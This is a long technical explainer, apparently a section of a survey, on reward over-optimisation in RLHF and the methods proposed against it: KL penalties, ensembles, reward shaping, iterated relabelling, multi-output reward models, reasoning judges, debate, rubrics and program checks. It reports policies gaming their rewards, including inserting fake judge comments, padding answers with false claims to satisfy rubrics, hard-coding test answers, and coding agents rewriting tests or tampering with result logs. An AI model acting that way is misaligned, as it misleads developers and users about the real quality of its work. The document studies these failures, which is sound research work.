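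In reinforcement learning, both teams found that an ensemble delays over-optimisation and that the policy still needs a KL penalty, so their findings are more similar than the papers' titles suggest.

### A KL penalty works like stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward plotted against distance from the starting policy followed the same curve in every run. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on that curve, but it didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance.

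The invented reinforcement learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.5 peaks at a gold reward of 1.36, at a distance of d = 2.7. A penalty that holds the policy at that distance gives the same gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run there. A penalty that holds it at d = 1 gives only 1.0. No penalty coefficient gives more than 1.36, because the penalty doesn't correct any of the proxy's errors.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so Gao and colleagues left it out of their other runs. They caution that this result could be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they couldn't explain why.

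The results of Coste and colleagues fit this account. When the policy was trained against a single proxy, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 kept its gold reward from falling by holding the policy back while that reward was still modest. An ensemble changes the score, so the policy can go further before its answers get worse, and a weak penalty is enough to stop it before that point. Either way, a developer needs some measure of true quality to choose the coefficient.

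### Limiting the reward for a high score

Another approach is to pay the policy less and less for raising a score that is already high. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference As Reward, or PAR. It replaces an answer's score r with

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. The researchers averaged over ten reference answers by default, but one worked about as well.

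An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, 4 points higher 0.98, and 8 points higher 0.9997. The first 2 points add 0.38, while going from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so the policy gains little from the extreme scores where a reward model is least reliable. But the order of the answers doesn't change. If a hacked answer scores 5 points above the reference and a sound one 2 points above it, their rewards are 0.99 and 0.88, so training still favours the hacked answer.

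Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO against a reward model of the same size. DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate at the end of training | Win rate at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
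| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The best checkpoint is the version of the policy that did best on a separate test set during training, which is why PAR's final version could slightly outscore it. PAR keeps the policy from collapsing after its peak, which gives the developer longer to stop training, but the second column shows that it doesn't produce a better policy than the best one trained on the unchanged score. When the researchers trained for twice as long, PAR held up, but rescaling and weight averaging did not. They expect even PAR to fail eventually.

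A drop from 70.5% to 0.1% is also much steeper than the gradual decline Gao and colleagues measured, and instability in PPO may account for some of it. PPO trains an extra network, the critic, to predict rewards, and Fu and colleagues found that large rewards disrupt the critic's training. When they switched to GRPO, which has no critic, training on the unchanged score caused no reward hacking in their set-up, and PAR gave only a slight advantage. PAR also compresses the gaps between scores, so it acts partly like a stronger KL penalty. Fu and colleagues report in their abstract that PAR's win rate was at least 5 percentage points above its competitors', but its lead over simple rescaling was 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction.

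### Discounting scores that a small error could reverse

PAR treats two answers with equal scores alike, however uncertain those scores are. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents SignCert-PO, a method that tries to distinguish between them.

GRPO and similar algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. An error in the score does the most damage when it reverses the sign of the advantage, because training then reinforces an answer it should suppress.

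With h for the answer's hidden state and w for the final layer's weights, the advantage is

A = w·(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average hidden state of the group. Changing the weights by a vector of length τ can change A by at most τ times the distance between h and h̄. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero, beyond which the sign flips, is therefore

Δ = |A| / (distance between h and h̄)

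Ono and colleagues pick a threshold ε and multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, and their hidden states lie 2 and 10 units from the group's average, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the nearer answer's advantage shrinks to 0.6, while the farther answer's becomes −1, so training makes the farther answer less likely. This is more drastic than the "down-weighting" the abstract describes. In one set of runs, the researchers set ε so that it reversed the sign of the advantage for 40% of the answers.

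They tested the method on summaries and general instructions, using gold models to compare the policy's answers with reference answers. In each test, the policy and its reward model started from the same language model. The ensemble combines three smaller reward models using the variance rule from Coste and colleagues.

| Task and language model | Starting policy | KL penalty only | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
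|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO beat the KL penalty alone in five of the six tests, most clearly with Pythia 1B. In that test, its final gold reward was higher than the best point of the run without it, so the gain was more than early stopping could have achieved. The method still needed a KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

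The gains were usually larger for the smaller model in a family, and they shrank when the reward model had more comparisons to train on. This fits the view that small reward models and small datasets leave more errors to correct. However, the policy changed size along with the reward model, and the larger models had a different judge. The researchers also chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

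The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tests, possibly because dividing a fixed number of parameters among three reward models makes each one weaker. But using larger reward models in the ensemble didn't help with Pythia 1B, which suggests that ensembles aren't a dependable remedy for over-optimisation.

### Labelling the policy's new answers

Ensembles and penalties are meant to limit the damage from a reward model that has gone out of date. A developer can also update the reward model by retraining it on new comparisons of the policy's current answers, then optimise the policy again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites Claude and the Llama models as systems developed this way.

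Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. Suppose a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains

(d/k) × (a − b log(d/k))

Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Compared with a single round over the same distance, the extra gain is

b d log k

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 10, one long round leaves the gold reward 1.5 below where it started, two rounds leave it 2.0 above, and four rounds leave it 5.4 above. The gain comes entirely from the b term, so relabelling doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which Gao and colleagues place in the a term.

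The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold indefinitely, because log k grows without limit. In this example, by the 23rd round the formula exceeds the most a perfect score could achieve, about 1.4d. The prediction also assumes that every round has a reward model as good as the first, which could require a full new dataset each time. Some of the predicted gain may therefore come from having more labels, whatever their source.

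### Four rounds in practice

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports an experiment with four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the current policy's answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy and used it to optimise a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

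After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the gold reward stayed above zero at the same KL divergences for policies restarted from the original model each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

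Training each proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best, but training on only the latest 1,000 instructions also gave much better results than the first round, with no more data. New labels therefore helped partly because they covered answers the policy had recently learned to write. Ziegler and colleagues also got better summaries, as judged by humans, when they gathered comparisons throughout training.

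The policy each round started from mattered as much as the data. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, that policy over-optimised early and never recovered. Its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Its answers had become less varied, so later rounds had few different answers to learn from. Starting from a mixture of the earlier policies' weights worked better, but it couldn't correct the runs that had over-optimised most.

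This makes the experiment an imperfect test of the b d log k formula. The formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, and that version did worst. Gao and colleagues also imagined short rounds, while each round in the experiment ran 6,000 steps of PPO, enough for the policy to over-optimise before any new labels arrived. The best version restarted the policy every round, so its distances didn't accumulate, and its reward model improved from round to round, so b probably didn't stay constant. Diminishing returns are consistent with log k, which rises by 0.69 from one round to two and by 0.29 from three to four, but many other formulas would flatten too.

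### What new labels miss

Repeated labelling corrects a reward model more readily when it overrates a kind of answer than when it underrates one. The policy writes more of the overrated answers, so labellers see them and the next reward model can learn that they are bad. It writes fewer of the underrated answers, so labellers may never get to compare them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* makes the related point that sampling may never produce the best answer if the policy gives it a very low probability. Developers can deliberately sample more unusual answers, but labellers then have to judge many poor ones.

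The four-round experiment also had a gold model that applied the same standard to every answer at almost no cost. In practice, people have to check each new batch, and the answers may become harder to judge as the policy improves. If labellers prefer convincing false claims to dull true ones, the policy's latest answers will contain more convincing false claims, and labellers will reward them again in each new round.

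## Is the scalar score to blame, or the ranking?

Most reward hacking comes from optimising a policy hard against an incomplete measure, not from the scalar score or the ranking. Policies also learn to exploit language-model judges, written checklists and program checks, which have no scalar output layer trained on rankings. Rankings do leave the zero point and the size of the gaps between scores undetermined, though ratings can supply both. A single score also can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but a model with more outputs can.

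### Ratings in place of rankings

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of label for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, so that they could compare them fairly. Labellers rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better of two answers and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped pairs on which labellers disagreed widely or had no overall preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training on rankings. Every reward model started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

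| Training signal | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Rankings, direction only | 91.5% |
| Rankings, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted rankings | 93.7% |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained only on rankings are practically tied, since sampling error alone is about half a point. The paper's text swaps their two scores. The weighted version multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly labellers preferred the winner. This closed most of the gap between ordinary rankings and ratings. Requiring a larger score difference for stronger preferences, as the Llama 2 team did, did not improve results overall.

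Ratings and rankings largely record the same opinions. The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same rating, labellers consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the rankings added some detail.

Ratings also give the scores a fixed meaning. The reward model trained on helpfulness ratings typically gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 2. The researchers' best model, which combined ratings and rankings, scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and these scores are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

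But ratings can't correct a labeller's mistake. Someone who overlooks a tenfold overdose will both rate and rank that answer too highly. The tie on RewardBench also doesn't show that the two kinds of reward model are equally hard to exploit, and the main reinforcement learning runs used only the combined model. The best run made the policy's answers 27% longer and raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 38.1% to 57.6%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

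### A reward model that can represent a cycle

Another option is to keep the rankings and replace the single score. A model can read two answers together and predict the winner, but comparing 64 answers this way takes 2,016 predictions, and the result can depend on which answer comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model, or GPM. It reads each answer once and represents it by a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, answer A gets two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and B gets b₁ and b₂. The model then predicts

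P(A preferred to B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

If the second number is 1 for every answer, the expression in brackets becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If both numbers can vary, the model can represent a cycle, which no set of single scores can do. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and each answer's coordinates are its two numbers, the expression is 0.87 for A against B, B against C and C against A. The first answer in each pair therefore wins 70% of the time.

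Zhang and colleagues built four artificial datasets of cyclic preferences by changing which quality decided each comparison. GPM predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. This shows that GPM can represent cycles, but not how often people's preferences form them.

The advantage is less certain on ordinary benchmarks. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested GPM on the harder RewardBench 2. The ranges in the table cover versions with different numbers of outputs.

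| Starting model | Benchmark | Bradley–Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench | 74.9% | 80.3–82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 90.6% | 91.4–91.9% |
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench 2 | 55.9% | 55.3–56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.7–70.1% |

GPM may also have trouble representing an answer that beats all the others. On the circle, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so no position beats all three of A, B and C. Huang and colleagues prove that more outputs can solve this for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of outputs there is a cycle for which the problem remains. They therefore add an ordinary score difference to GPM's formula. The best of these hybrids scored 57.6% with Gemma and 71.0% with Llama. The Llama gain of 0.85 points over Bradley–Terry is hard to distinguish from noise, because removing one technical constraint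 lowered accuracy by 0.97 points in one version of the Llama hybrid and raised it by 0.58 in another.

Training a policy again requires a single number for each answer, because that number sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces the answer. Zhang and colleagues use an answer's average result against other answers from the current policy. Suppose the policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. C beats A and loses to B, so its average is 0.8 × 0.87 − 0.1 × 0.87, or 0.61, while A's is 0 and B's is −0.61. Training makes C more common, which then raises B's average. An answer's reward therefore changes with the policy, but it is still one number at each step.

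This didn't stop policies from writing longer answers. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds with each kind of reward model, using two sizes of reward model and two training algorithms. In all four comparisons, the policy trained with GPM had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the policy trained with Bradley–Terry, but a lower length-corrected win rate. Its answers were 17% to 65% longer.

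### Scoring several qualities

A reward model can also predict separate scores for qualities such as correctness and coherence, so a policy would have to satisfy several measures at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, using one language model with two output layers. One layer learns a single score from rankings, and the other learns several scores from ratings. Training adjusts the shared layers beneath them for both tasks.

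The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built on Gemma 2B, using 40,000 ranked pairs and about 20,000 rated answers.

| Output | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Single score from rankings | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Average of several quality scores | 55.8% | 65.4% |

The multi-quality model was weaker on its own, and joint training helped both. The researchers then optimised a Gemma 2B policy on prompts from the same source as the ranked pairs. In best-of-n with up to 405 answers, the gold reward, measured by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, fell with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the jointly trained one. The jointly trained model also did best in a second test, with prompts from a different source than its training data.

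In these optimisation tests, the single score from the jointly trained model worked about as well as an average of both outputs. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to recognise several qualities, and it remained when the policy optimised only one number. Adding qualities doesn't always help. In the experiment by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, predicting all five ratings was slightly less accurate than predicting helpfulness alone.

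### Judges that reason before they score

Developers can drop the learned output layer and ask a language model to judge each answer in words. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested it on competition-style maths problems with checkable final answers. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge reasoned about each solution and gave a verdict eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

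The policy soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answer was right. The policy began to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

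Reasoning gave the judge some protection. When the researchers turned off reasoning and limited replies to fewer than fifty words, the policy exploited the judge sooner. Having the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one also led to faster exploitation, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The judge may have picked up human preferences during training, so rankings could still be an indirect cause, but the failure didn't require a reward model trained on rankings.

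### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues then turned the task into a debate, training the same policy as both solver and critic. The critic read the solution and argued against it, and the judge read both before deciding. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The main experiment compared this policy with a baseline trained on the judge without a critic, and with a third policy trained on a program that checked the final answer.

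| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program check | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, which is 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program check. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the gain, because a developer doesn't know when to stop training if nobody can check the answers.

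Some of this stability may come from slower optimisation. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Debate also needed a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Against a weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the standard one.

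Kenton and colleagues expect the players in a debate to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also warn that plausible but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect in subjective tasks than in maths.

### Written rubrics

A rubric divides quality into criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. The reward is usually the points earned divided by the total points available. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for mentioning risk factors. An answer that does the first two earns a reward of 0.8. Adding a paragraph on risk factors raises the reward to 1, even if the paragraph contains a false claim, because no criterion covers false claims.

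*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. The researchers measured the mistakes by the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one of them.

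A better judge couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the reference judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

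The rubrics' weights suggest why. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or other things it should avoid. Listing useful facts is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The trained policies wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. These results come from language-model judges and one training run per setting. Such judges often favour long answers, but that bias doesn't explain why they preferred the starting policy, which wrote shorter ones.

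The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely the policy is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns what the rubric requires. Within each run, the size of this gap tracked the reference judges' rubric scores with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 training steps of theirs. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover because it only measures progress towards the rubric.

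*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead uses a second, stronger judge from a different model family to grade the same answers as the training judge every 20 training steps. A growing gap between their scores is a sign of hacking.

### Rewards checked by a program

For maths and code, a program can often replace the judge. It gives the same result every time, so labellers' tastes and disagreements don't affect the reward. In the debate experiment, the program check produced the most accurate policy. It also produced a wider gap than the judge did between reward on training problems and reward on new ones, for reasons the researchers don't yet understand.

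A program can still check only part of what a developer wants. If it tests a sorting function on two lists, a function with those two sorted lists hard-coded will pass. If it checks only the final answer to a maths problem, a lucky guess with an invented explanation gets the same score as a valid proof. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that cheat more directly, by rewriting the tests they are supposed to pass or interfering with the logs that record their results.

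The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, which rewarded passing two easy tests, may be another example, but the cause is uncertain because the problem descriptions were cut off.

### Where scalar reward models are still used

Scalar reward models remain attractive because they take little compute. After processing an answer, a scalar model needs about as much computation as generating one token, while a judge that explains its verdict may generate hundreds. For best-of-64, a judge that writes 300 tokens per answer would generate 19,200 tokens for every prompt.

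In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues call reward models critical to training open models such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4, both from 2024. They recommend Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning, rating-trained models for filtering data, and explanation-writing judges for helping human reviewers. The 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues still presents the Bradley–Terry reward model as standard in RLHF. It describes AI judges as a cheaper replacement for human labellers, and program checks as a source of rewards for maths and code. Neither source establishes which rewards trained the leading chatbots of 2026.

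A developer can also combine the methods, using a program to check answers to maths problems, a rubric to grade medical explanations and a scalar reward model to score general chat, where it is hard to write down what makes one reply better than another.

### Separating the causes

| Failure | Main cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The zero point and score gaps are arbitrary | Rankings | Ratings; for the gaps, recording the strength of preferences |
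| No scores fit preferences that form a cycle | The single score | Several outputs per answer |
| One reward can't suit groups that want opposite things | Combining their judgements | Separate rewards for different groups |
| Convincing false claims earn a high reward | Judges who don't or can't check | Independent checks of the facts |
| Answers get worse while the reward rises | Optimising an imperfect measure | A more accurate measure, or less optimisation |

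The last failure isn't confined to scalar reward models trained on rankings. It also appeared when policies trained against a language-model judge without a critic and against written rubrics, and it occurs in direct preference optimisation too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random error

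The same description fits a reward model trained on rankings. A policy can raise its score by improving the answer or by exploiting the reward model's bias, and it will exploit the bias whenever that is easier. Changing the source of the reward changes which biases the policy can exploit. A ranking model may give too much reward for length, a rubric for extra claims, and a test suite for code that passes only those tests.
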